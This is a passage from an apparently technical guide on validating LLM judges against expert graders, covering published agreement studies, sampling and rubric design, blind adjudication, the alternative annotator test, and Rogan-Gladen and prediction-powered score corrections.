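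Han's team tested 54 models as judges, using the two-prompt Ragas metric. They calculated each judge's kappa with each of the three experts and averaged the results, which makes the average comparable with the kappa between two experts. Mixtral 8x22B (0.813), Gemma 3 27B (0.812) and Llama 3 70B (0.811) scored slightly above the human kappa. Of the 54 judges, 27 reached the top tier, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average grade and a kappa no more than one standard deviation below the human kappa.

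The other 27 did not, so the study supports trusting particular judges, not LLM judges in general. A model's age and reputation were also poor guides to how well it matched the experts. GPT-5-chat's scores correlated at 0.81 with the experts' average, and those of the much older Llama 3 70B at 0.88.

The conditions favored agreement. The experts had to reach 80% accuracy in their pilot before the main grading began, and both they and the judges had a reference answer. A kappa of 0.80 between people is a sign that the task was clear. People grading vaguer answers, or with less training, would agree less with each other, and the judge would probably agree less with them too.

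### Correctness when the reference is missing or wrong

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge's agreement with human graders depends on having a reference answer. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, mostly difficult ones about business and finance. Three analysts with finance-related degrees graded each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus. They also recorded whether each judge could answer the question itself. The table gives kappa with the analysts' consensus for three of the five judges.

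| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.21 on those it couldn't. Part of that drop may come from prevalence, since most other models probably couldn't answer the second group either, and kappa falls when nearly all the answers are bad. But prevalence can't explain why kappa for that group rose from 0.21 to 0.67 when GPT-4o was given a reference, because the answers it judged were the same.

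Across all the questions, GPT-4o without a reference had a kappa of 0.48, which is moderate on most scales. Agreement was weaker on the harder questions, so a team that applied the overall figure to a harder set would expect far too much agreement.

The reference answer has to be correct, but a person need not have written it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judge's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had verified them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. References can also be wrong by accident. The team checked the 40 GPT-4 reference answers for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

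This limits where the result of Han and colleagues applies. A judge that sees only the question and the retrieved passages, like the one in Palnikov and Gavrilova's Kubernetes study, is doing a different task, and so is a judge with an out-of-date answer key.

### The university policy chatbot

The study closest to the expense example is also one of the smallest. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) evaluated an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. They wrote 43 questions with reference answers, including some that needed several policies to answer and some that were attempts to misuse the assistant. Three people graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for groundedness and for correctness. The judge, GPT-5.4, used the same scale and was given three worked examples and the retrieved passages. A filter blocked four questions before any search,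 so the groundedness results cover the other 39.

They graded two versions of the assistant, both built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The deployed version used a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run, and the other used the full-precision copy on an outside service. Linear-weighted kappa measures agreement between the judge and the median of the three human grades.

| | Groundedness, compressed | Groundedness, full precision | Correctness, compressed | Correctness, full precision |
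|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average (0–2) | 1.632 | 1.701 | 1.240 | 1.434 |
| Judge's average (0–2) | 1.667 | 1.718 | 1.442 | 1.481 |
| Exact matches | 28 of 39 | 29 of 39 | 18 of 43 | 30 of 43 |
| Kappa, judge and people | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.144 | 0.463 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the people | 0.894 | 0.661 | 0.687 | 0.643 |

(The judge's averages for the full-precision version cover three runs of the assistant. The other figures come from one.)

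For groundedness on the compressed version, the judge's and humans' average grades differ by only 0.035, but kappa is 0.40. The judge's grade differed from the human median on 11 of the 39 answers, and the grades that were too high nearly cancelled those that were too low. The judge would have been a poor tool for finding the ungrounded answers, though it would have looked almost perfect to anyone who compared only the averages.

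For correctness, kappa was 0.144 on one version and 0.463 on the other, with the same questions, judge and prompt. The share of exact matches also rose, from 42% to 70%, so the way kappa treats lopsided grades doesn't fully explain the difference. Farinas and colleagues suggest that the judge and people agree more when answers are better. That is plausible, but two versions are too few to establish it, and these two also differed in hosting and surrounding software.

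The judge's errors would have misled a university choosing between the versions. Correctness was 0.194 higher for the full-precision copy than for the compressed one when people scored it, but only about 0.04 higher when the judge did. The judge scored the compressed copy much more leniently, and this difference in error rates hid most of the loss from compression, even though both versions were copies of one model.

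On the compressed version, people agreed with each other much more than the judge agreed with them. The average kappa between two people was 0.87 for groundedness and 0.60 for correctness, against 0.40 and 0.14 for the judge. On the full-precision version, the judge's kappa with people for groundedness stayed near 0.4, but alpha among the people was 0.661, down from 0.894 on the compressed version. The judge was still well short of the human level, but the gap was smaller because people agreed less with each other.

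The team also had GPT-5.4 rank seven models, including itself, and it put itself first. To check this, they added Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B as judges. Both also put GPT-5.4 first, and the order changed only by swaps between neighbours. But GPT-5.4's lead in its own ranking (0.067) was smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.08), so the study can't rule out self-preference. The judges also differed in how harshly they graded. The weakest model scored 1.17 with GPT-5.4 and 0.83 with Qwen.

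On the full-precision answers, which people had also graded, the three judges agreed with each other about as well as the three people did. Alpha for correctness was 0.71 among the judges and 0.64 among the people. But GPT-5.4's kappa with the people on those answers was 0.46, so agreement among the judges was again a poor substitute for agreement with people.

With about 40 answers, each of these kappas has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The difference between 0.400 and 0.389 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the true rise could be much smaller or larger than the measured one, from 0.144 to 0.463. The assistant's document collection also had only ten passages. The study is too small to give a general figure for policy chatbots, but it shows that a result for one version of an assistant may not hold for the next.

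### Changes of task and human standard

It seems safer to borrow a figure from a review than from a single study. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks. Ten of them reported kappas for agreement with experts that the reviewers could compare. These ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

The reviewers chose not to combine such results into one estimate because the studies differ in task, judge, grading guide and human standard. Individual results in the review support that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. GPT-4o reached 0.88 on the quality of medical images, but its scores for the safety of counselling replies correlated at only 0.48 with experts' scores. The median may also overstate how well judges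 generally agree with humans, since a team that finds poor agreement has less reason to use the judge and publish the result.

The choice of human standard can matter as much as the task. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is very easy to meet, because when grades are yes or no and the experts disagree, any verdict will match at least one of them.

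Some published agreement figures are ambiguous. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a finance benchmark, had three professionals check 10% of the items for each of 21 tasks, and gives kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 as evidence that its judges replicate expert grading. But the table's caption describes the values as averages between pairs of experts. If the caption is right, the values may show that the experts agreed with each other, not that the judges agreed with the experts.

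Agreement on legal questions has varied widely. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) used questions about the EU's AI Act, and a human reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 sampled cases. With a sample of that size, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a reviewer who sees the verdict first is more likely to accept it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades on a Polish exam for members of the public procurement appeals body differed substantially from the examining committee's.

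Even the direction of the error differs between studies. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that its judge consistently scored long financial tasks higher than human graders did, even with a detailed grading guide, although the guide raised the correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.62. The judge in the statute-law study by Chae and colleagues was too strict by ten points out of 100. The chatbot judge was too generous on the compressed version by 0.202 on a two-point scale, which is also ten points out of 100. A team that corrected a correctness score of 80% would report 90% if it used the error from the statute-law study and 70% if it used the error from the chatbot study.

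### Changes of language

Researchers who work in languages other than English rely especially often on agreement figures from other studies, because qualified graders are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language, but not always in the language that needed checking.

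Mendonca and colleagues built a judge of dialogue quality for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Boughorbel and Hawasly translated an English benchmark into Arabic and relied on evidence of the judge's performance in English. Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the languages it covers.

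Where researchers did check, agreement tended to be worse in languages with little training data. Watts and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people when scoring single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and when answers depended on cultural knowledge. Hada and colleagues tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it tended to give high scores when people disagreed, most of all in languages with fewer resources or non-Latin scripts. Fu and Liu found that judges' consistency across 25 languages averaged a kappa of only about 0.3, and that neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it.

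The review recommends checking the judge on a representative sample in each language. If the expense assistant answers in English and Swahili, a good result in English doesn't show how well the judge scores the Swahili answers. A single average over both languages would hide a problem with the Swahili scores if most of the questions were in English.

### When borrowing is defensible

Published agreement is a sound basis for choosing a judge. A team that has reference answers could reasonably start with one of the judges that did well in the study by Han and colleagues, though the results of Krumdick and colleagues are a good reason to verify those references first. Both decisions make sense even if the judge's kappa is different on the team's own answers. If the judge does worse than expected, the team has lost some time but has not published a false claim.

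A team can also defensibly use published results as stated assumptions if it uses a range of them. It can take the lowest and highest sensitivity and specificity from comparable studies and calculate the true accuracy each pair implies. The borrowed figures are useful if the conclusion holds even with the worst pair. It is much harder to justify picking the most flattering study and treating its figures as if the team had measured them itself.

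Borrowed rates can sometimes be ruled out without any human labels. Suppose the expense team's judge marks 80% of cited sentences as fully supported, and the team wants to borrow GPT-4o's sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 73% from the TREC study. A judge with those rates would pass 75% of sentences on average if all of them were fully supported, and fewer if some were not. On a large test set, a score of 80% would be very unlikely, so the rates almost certainly don't describe this team's judge. A score that is consistent with the rates would not show that they are right.

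To support a claim about absolute accuracy, the earlier study must match much more closely. It should have used the same judge version and prompt, the same kind of evidence, similar questions in the same language, answers from a very similar system, and graders who applied the standard the team cares about. In the chatbot study, the two versions met nearly all of these conditions, but their correctness kappas still differed by 0.32. The team's own earlier study is the most likely to qualify. If the company validated its judge last month and has since replaced a few questions with similar ones, it can reasonably rely on the old result for a while.

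Much of the evidence is also dated, because it concerns GPT-4o and other models that many teams no longer use. Newer judges may well be better, but we can't tell by how much from studies of older models. The low correctness kappas in the chatbot study, however, came from the much newer GPT-5.4.

A small study of the team's own answers will often be more informative than a large study of someone else's. With even 100 graded answers, a team can estimate its judge's kappa to within about 0.14. The published kappas in this section range from 0.13 to 0.88, and a team that has graded none of its own answers has little basis for deciding where its judge falls in that range.

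## Drawing and labelling an expert sample

A team that grades its own sample first decides what the sample has to show. It then draws the answers, writes a rubric (the rules for grading), and has at least two qualified people grade the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. It measures how well the graders agree and settles their disagreements before comparing the result with the judge's verdicts. The comparison comes last because, if someone edits the rubric after seeing where the judge and the graders differ, the edits will tend to favour the judge.

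### Deciding what the sample must show

The right sample depends on what the team wants to measure. A sample for estimating how often the expense assistant is right must represent all its answers. A sample for estimating the judge's specificity must contain plenty of bad answers, which a good assistant rarely produces. Comparing two assistants requires the judge's error rates on each, which roughly doubles the grading.

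It also helps to write down beforehand which result would change the plan, for example that the team will write a new judge prompt if specificity is below 0.7. Otherwise the team can call almost any kappa acceptable afterwards.

### Drawing the answers

The answers should come from the systems and test set in the report, because a judge's error rates can differ between systems. The judge should also run exactly as it did for the reported scores. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, departed slightly from this by having its judge grade facts in batches for the main results but one at a time for the comparison with people, so the comparison doesn't cover any errors that batching causes.

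The sample should exclude any answers the team used to improve the judge's prompt. A prompt revised until it gets 50 graded answers right will look better on those 50 than on new ones. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) observes that LLM-judge systems rarely separate the data used to revise the prompt from the data used to test it.

The simplest method is to draw answers at random. Every answer has the same chance of selection, so the results need no reweighting, but the sample will contain few bad answers. The table is based on an assistant that answers correctly 90% of the time and the moderate judge from earlier, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

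| Random answers graded | Good answers expected | Bad answers expected | 95% margin on sensitivity | 95% margin on specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | ±0.06 | ±0.28 |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | ±0.04 | ±0.20 |
| 400 | 360 | 40 | ±0.03 | ±0.14 |
| 800 | 720 | 80 | ±0.02 | ±0.10 |

A sample of 100 answers gives the team only a rough estimate of the judge's specificity. If 10 of the answers are bad and the judge catches 7 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.89.

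High overall agreement can hide this gap. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLMs could replace people in checking items in a grammar benchmark. The LLMs matched the majority of a separate group of people on 94–95% of items, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9–20% of the items that people rejected, while a single person found 47%.

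### Stratifying the sample

A stratified sample sorts the answers into groups and draws a set number from each. Grouping by system or topic guarantees that a small but important topic, such as lost receipts, is represented. Grouping by the judge's verdict brings in more bad answers. Suppose the moderate judge has graded 1,000 answers (the team can see only the last column):

| | Good | Bad | Total |
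|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passed** | 810 | 30 | 840 |
| **Judge rejected** | 90 | 70 | 160 |

If the team draws 50 answers from each row, it can expect about 24 bad ones instead of 10. It then has to reweight, because rejected answers make up half the sample but only 16% of the test set. Without reweighting, the estimated sensitivity would be about 0.63 and the specificity 0.92, so a judge that is lenient with bad answers would look strict. Counting each passed answer as 840/50 = 16.8 answers and each rejected one as 160/50 = 3.2 restores the true rates of 0.90 and 0.70.

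This equal split still doesn't improve the estimate of specificity, which depends on how many bad answers the judge let through. The sample contains only about two of those, compared with three in a random sample, so the margin is ±0.31, slightly worse than before. The split is better for studying the judge's rejections, and it narrows the margin on the assistant's accuracy from ±0.06 to ±0.05.

To measure specificity, the team needs another signal of which answers the judge may have wrongly passed, such as a second judge, a low token F1, or a topic on which the assistant often fails. Suppose a second judge rejects 100 of the 840 passed answers, including 24 of the 30 bad ones. The team grades 25 answers that the first judge rejected, 30 that only the second rejected, and 45 that both passed. After reweighting, these 100 graded answers give a margin of ±0.20 on specificity. A random sample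 would need 200 answers to match that. The second judge helps even though 76 of its 100 extra rejections are mistakes, because people decide which answers are bad. The weak point is the group that both judges passed, where each graded answer represents about 16, so finding one bad answer more or less changes the estimate considerably.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, used this kind of design. Two judges graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One author labelled all 252 without seeing either verdict, plus 252 on which the judges agreed. DeepSeek, the main judge, matched the author on three in five of the disputed cases. Its overall agreement with the author was 91.4% after the sample was reweighted to reflect how rare disputed cases were among the 3,000 responses. Without reweighting, the figure would have been about 77%.

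Some studies balance the sample and do not reweight. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) drew 50 answers the judge had passed and 50 it had failed, to remove the effect of prevalence on kappa. Its combined kappa of 0.82 applies to that balanced set, and kappa on the system's normal mix of answers could be quite different.

### How many human reviews are needed

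If the aim is to estimate the assistant's accuracy, the judge's grades can reduce the number of human grades needed, provided the team combines the two in a corrected score. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out by how much. Let n* be the number of human grades that would give the desired precision without a judge, N the number of answers the judge grades, and R² the squared correlation between judge and human grades. Rearranged, Kim's variance formula gives the number of human grades as

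n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

With n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.7, 65 human grades are enough. The judge in the invented table of 200 answers agreed with people on 87% of answers, but its R² is only 0.38, so with N = 1,000 the team needs 134 human grades. Running the judge on more answers soon stops helping, because the number of human grades needed never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 124 here.

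Kim also shows how to divide human grading between two kinds of answer when the judge predicts human grades well on one (R² = 0.8) and poorly on the other (R² = 0.3). With 500 answers of each kind, the best design needs 33 human grades for the first and 61 for the second, 94 in total. Sampling both at the same rate needs about 101, only slightly more. The largest reduction Kim reports for designs like this is 12.9%. A split that puts most of the grading on the kind the judge predicts well needs 195 grades. These calculations require an estimate of R² before the study begins, usually from a pilot, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate.

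*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which answers people should grade. It assumes that several other LLMs have already graded the whole test set, which is cheap. The method draws 20 random subsets, each containing as many answers as the team can have people grade. It calculates how well the judge agrees with the other LLMs on each subset, and keeps the one where that agreement is closest to their agreement on the full test set. People then grade that subset, and their agreement with the judge is the estimate for the full test set.

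Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, Metric Match cut the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels to reach the same error. It also did better than stratifying by the judge's score. Its advantage was less decisive for determining whether a judge clears a threshold, where it beat random selection in 65% of comparisons.

Metric Match suits a team that wants a single agreement figure on a small budget. It is not designed to give an unbiased estimate, and it depends on the other LLMs disagreeing with the judge in much the way people do, which is doubtful for mistakes that all the models share. A team that plans to correct its judge score should instead draw its sample with known probabilities, because the usual corrections and their confidence intervals depend on those probabilities.

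### Writing the rubric

The rubric should apply the same standard as the judge's prompt. If people can accept "a month after you get back" under the rubric but the prompt requires an exact match, a difference in rules will look like a judge error. Two or three people should try the rubric on about 20 answers from outside the sample, discuss where they differed, revise the rubric and then freeze it.

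Finer grades reduce agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users disagree with them, and one of its labels had four options. Two people agreed on that label with a kappa of only 0.54. On the items where they did agree, the judge matched them 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the four options into two, the match rate rose to 85.2%. If a report will only give the share of correct answers, a yes-or-no rubric is usually enough.

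For groundedness, the team should also match the labels to the reported score, labelling either individual claims or whole answers. A Ragas-style average over claims needs claim labels. Labellers can use the claims that the judge extracted, without seeing its verdicts, but they should also flag any that misrepresent the answer, because errors in splitting the answer into claims affect the score too.

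Labelling individual claims shows where a judge goes wrong, and each label takes little time once the grader has read the source. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, two annotators labelled 741 facts, and the researchers grouped the faithfulness items by meeting so that annotators read each transcript only once. Among the faithfulness items on which the two annotators agreed, the judge was too generous in 32 cases and too strict in 2.

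However, a judge's errors on claims from the same answer may be correlated, so these claims provide less information than the same number of independent claims. To estimate the equivalent number of independent claims, the team should divide the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)·r, where m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between the judge's errors within an answer. *Averaging Bias* (2026) had an annotator label 492 sentences from 100 summaries. With an assumed r of 0.3, these would be equivalent to about 226 independent sentences. The same applies to answers that share a question. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) allowed for this when planning its sample of 480 items, which covered only ten medical questions.

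### Choosing the graders and hiding the judge's verdicts

Checking groundedness mostly takes careful reading, so trained lay graders can often do it for an expense policy. Checking correctness without a reliable reference answer requires someone who knows the rules. Experts can be very expensive, with Unell and colleagues citing rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of only three experts per study, and 13 of its 49 studies used none.

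One way to save expert time is to have an expert and a lay grader both grade a pilot batch. If they agree about as well as two experts would, lay graders can grade the rest.

Graders should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own. Suppose a grader working alone would agree with the judge on 80% of answers. If the grader sees the verdict first and adopts it in half of the remaining cases, agreement rises to 90% although the judge is no better. Agreement between graders also rises, because the same verdict sways both of them, so a high human–human kappa would not reveal the problem. Some projects show the verdict anyway because it saves time. When the TREC assessors saw GPT-4o's labels first, exact matches rose, and the labels' influence may explain part of that rise.

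Graders should also not know which system wrote an answer, which group it was drawn from, or what the other grader decided. The workflow study hid the judge's verdict and rationale, an automatic score, and the names of the model and method. Shuffling a stratified sample also matters, because a grader who sees 50 rejected answers in a row will start to expect errors.

### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

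In the most informative design, every grader grades every answer. At three minutes an answer, a second grader adds ten hours of work for a sample of 200, so teams often have more than one person grade only part of the sample. In the workflow study, both annotators graded 22 of the 100 answers. Their kappa on those 22 was 0.82, but with so few answers the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.

According to SnipVote's 2026 news digest of the paper *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (September 2026), when pairs of graders share only 5% of items, validation can lead to the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time and can pick the wrong judge as the best of ten 65% of the time. The overlap recommended in the digest is about 25% for judges that are not close to the threshold. Concentrating the shared items in the most informative groups can halve the rate at which validation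 wrongly rejects a judge. For a sample of 100 or 200 answers, full overlap is usually feasible and avoids the problem.

The team should calculate agreement from the original, independent grades, before any discussion. If low agreement leads the team to change the rubric, people have to grade the sample again.

To get one label per answer, the team can take the majority of three grades, or have two people grade and a third, the adjudicator, decide the answers they disagree on. Suppose grades are yes or no and each person is wrong on 5% of answers, independently. Two graders then disagree on 9.5% of answers. If the adjudicator grades those without seeing the first two grades, the final labels are wrong on 0.7% of answers. A majority of three has the same error rate but takes 3 grades per answer instead of about 2.1. Letting the two graders discuss their differences is cheaper still, but the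 more senior or more confident one may prevail.

Dropping disputed answers makes the judge look better, because they tend to be the hard ones. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which used LLMs to classify news events about political pressure on the US central bank, makes this point about its own validation. The models' majority label matched the human majority label 81% of the time, after the researchers excluded the 10 items, out of 250, on which three people had chosen three different labels. Agreement between individual people and individual models was much closer to the 67–68% between people. The exclusions don't explain all of that difference, because taking a majority on each side also averages out individual errors.

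A team can also leave disputed answers unresolved and report accuracy as a range. If two experts agree that 150 of 200 answers are correct and 30 are incorrect, but split on the other 20, the assistant's accuracy on the sample is between 75% and 85%. A range is less tidy than a single figure, but it helps keep readers from treating the judge's score as more precise than the expert labels used to check it.

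Whichever method the team chooses, it should publish the number of disputed items with the results. *CheckerBench* (2026) had three people label each of 600 items and reported that they disagreed on 57. For each set of 100 items, it also reported the four counts comparing the judge's labels with the majority's. In one set, the majority marked only 22 items negative and the judge got 19 of those right, so a reader can calculate that the judge's specificity could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.95.

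### The alternative annotator test

Once the labels are final, the team can calculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity, but none of these has an agreed pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether the judge can replace a human grader. The test compares the judge with each human grader in turn, using the other graders' grades as the standard.

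1. Leave out one expert. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same grade as the judge, and the share who gave the same grade as the expert left out.
2. Let ρ_f be the proportion of answers on which the judge matches the others at least as well as that expert does, and ρ_h the proportion on which the expert matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
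3. Test the null hypothesis that ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε with a paired t-test over the answers. The margin ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the graders are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and adjust the p-values for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

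Suppose two experts and the judge mark the answer "You have a month after you get back" correct, and the third expert marks it incorrect. If the third expert is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining experts and the third expert agrees with neither, so the judge scores higher. If either of the other two is left out, the remaining experts disagree, so the judge and the left-out expert each agree with one of them and tie.

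The test needs at least three annotators. With ε = 0.2, judges that could pass usually did so with fewer than 100 items, and in half the datasets with fewer than 50. With ε = 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150. Six models, all older ones such as GPT-4o, were tested on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but results varied a lot between tasks, and even between aspects of one task.

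Passing the test supports using the judge in place of one more grader from the same pool, on the same task. It doesn't show that the judge score equals the assistant's accuracy, and it can show very little when most answers in the sample have the same label. Suppose three experts grade 100 answers perfectly, 10 of the answers are bad, and the judge marks all 100 as good. Each expert beats the judge on 10 answers and ties on 90, so ρ_h − ρ_f = 0.10. This is significantly below the margin of 0.2 (t = −3.3), so the judge passes the test even though it missed every bad answer. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a team should use if its assistant rarely gives bad answers.

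*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original paper, drops the requirement that the same people grade every answer, though each answer still needs at least three human grades. The procedure resamples the answers many times, draws three human grades for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. The judge passes only if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that these mixed panels agree more than the all-human panels, or less by under a set margin. If the sample is too small to show this, the judge fails. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha. In the example of the three perfect experts, the humans never disagree, so the margin is zero and the judge that passes everything would fail.

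About 100 items were often enough for this test too, though yes-or-no grades need more. Across 18 newer models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. On one image dataset with known correct labels, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below about 0.1.

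A judge that passes either test can still produce false findings. Arawjo describes a judge with "substantial" human agreement whose raw scores showed a highly significant difference that was not real. The human labels are therefore still needed after validation to correct the judge's scores.

### When experts disagree or make mistakes

Experts are an imperfect standard, and even a small error rate can make a judge's measured specificity much too low. Suppose an assistant gives 900 good and 100 bad answers, and a single expert mislabels 5% of each. The expert then labels 140 answers bad, of which 95 are bad and 45 are good. A perfect judge would pass those 45, so its measured specificity would be 95/140 = 0.68. With two graders and blind adjudication of their disagreements, the same calculation gives 0.94. This is the best argument for paying for a second grader, and a reason to be wary of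 low specificities measured against one person.

Many teams recheck the experts' labels only where they differ from the judge's. With yes-or-no grades, any label they change will then match the judge's, so agreement can rise but not fall. A fairer recheck also includes answers on which the judge and the experts agreed, without telling the reviewer which are which.

Disagreement is a deeper problem when the experts aren't making mistakes, because a rubric can allow several reasonable readings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this rating indeterminacy and criticises the usual practice of making raters pick one grade. For example, if the policy says to claim "promptly" and the assistant says "within a few weeks", two competent graders might never agree on the grade. The team can let graders mark every grade they would accept, and count the judge as wrong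 only when its grade is outside that set. This is fairer to the judge but also more lenient, so the report has to state that this standard was used.

Sometimes annotators agree too little for an expert sample to help. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a non-expert and a professional annotation team label 90 items from astronomy abstracts, and their kappa was 0.17. The LLM judge agreed with the professionals slightly better than the non-expert did, but the paper concludes that neither people nor models converged reliably on these labels. The models agreed with each other at about 0.6, so a team that had checked its judge only against other models would have missed the problem. When human agreement is this low, the label needs a new definition before anyone reports human or model scores for it.

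## Correcting a judge score with the expert sample

An expert sample shows how often the judge passes bad answers and rejects good ones, and a team can also use those error rates to correct the judge score. The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, and sometimes the human grades alone give a more precise estimate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The equation for the judge score, given earlier, starts from true accuracy and ends with the score. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved it in the other direction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

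θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here p is the judge score on the test set, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on the expert sample. The denominator is Youden's J.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers. In a separate sample, experts graded 100 answers as good and 100 as bad. The judge passed 90 of the good answers and rejected 70 of the bad ones. The corrected score is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50/0.60 = 0.83.

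All three inputs are estimates, so all three add to the variance:

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ̂²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²,

where n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the expert sample. In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00016, 0.00006 and 0.00063. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0023 and a 95% margin of ±0.095. The raw score had a margin of only ±0.025, but that ignored the judge's errors.

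Three quarters of the variance comes from the sensitivity estimate, which is based on 100 answers. Running the judge on more answers therefore barely narrows the margin, which would still be ±0.085 with an unlimited test set. A weak judge makes the margin much wider because the formula divides by J², which at J = 0.2 multiplies the bracketed terms by 25.

Lee and colleagues use a version of this interval that adds one success and one failure to each measured error rate, and about two of each to the judge score, to guard against overconfidence in small samples. In the example, their interval runs from 0.75 to 0.94. In their simulations of the same judge, with 100 graded answers of each kind, it contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at each of the 21 levels they tried. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did.

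They also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous chatbots' replies. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate how often each of six models won. In each of 100 random splits, they measured the judge's error rates on 10% of the votes and corrected its scores on the rest. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

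### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. PPI takes the judge's average score on the test set and adds the average of human grade minus judge grade on the expert sample. It doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

In the invented table of 200 graded answers, people passed 80% and the judge passed 77%, so the judge's pass rate was three points too low. If the same judge passes 80% of 1,000 more answers, the PPI estimate is 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83.

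A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

θ̂ = h + λ·(p_test − p_sample),

where h is the human average on the sample, and the other two terms are the judge's averages on the test set and the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the human average alone. PPI++ picks the λ that minimises the variance, so a judge that agrees poorly with people gets little weight. Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate fits the same formula, with λ = 1/J.

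| Estimate | λ | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0 | 0.800 |
| PPI++ | 0.49 | 0.815 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.830 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/0.65 = 1.54 | 0.846 |

The four estimates differ because they make different use of the judge's two averages, 80% on the test set and 77% on the sample. If both sets are random draws from the same pool of answers, the three-point gap is due to chance, and a small adjustment is best. If the test set contains a higher share of good answers than the sample, the judge's scores understate the difference by a factor of J, and dividing the gap by J corrects for this.

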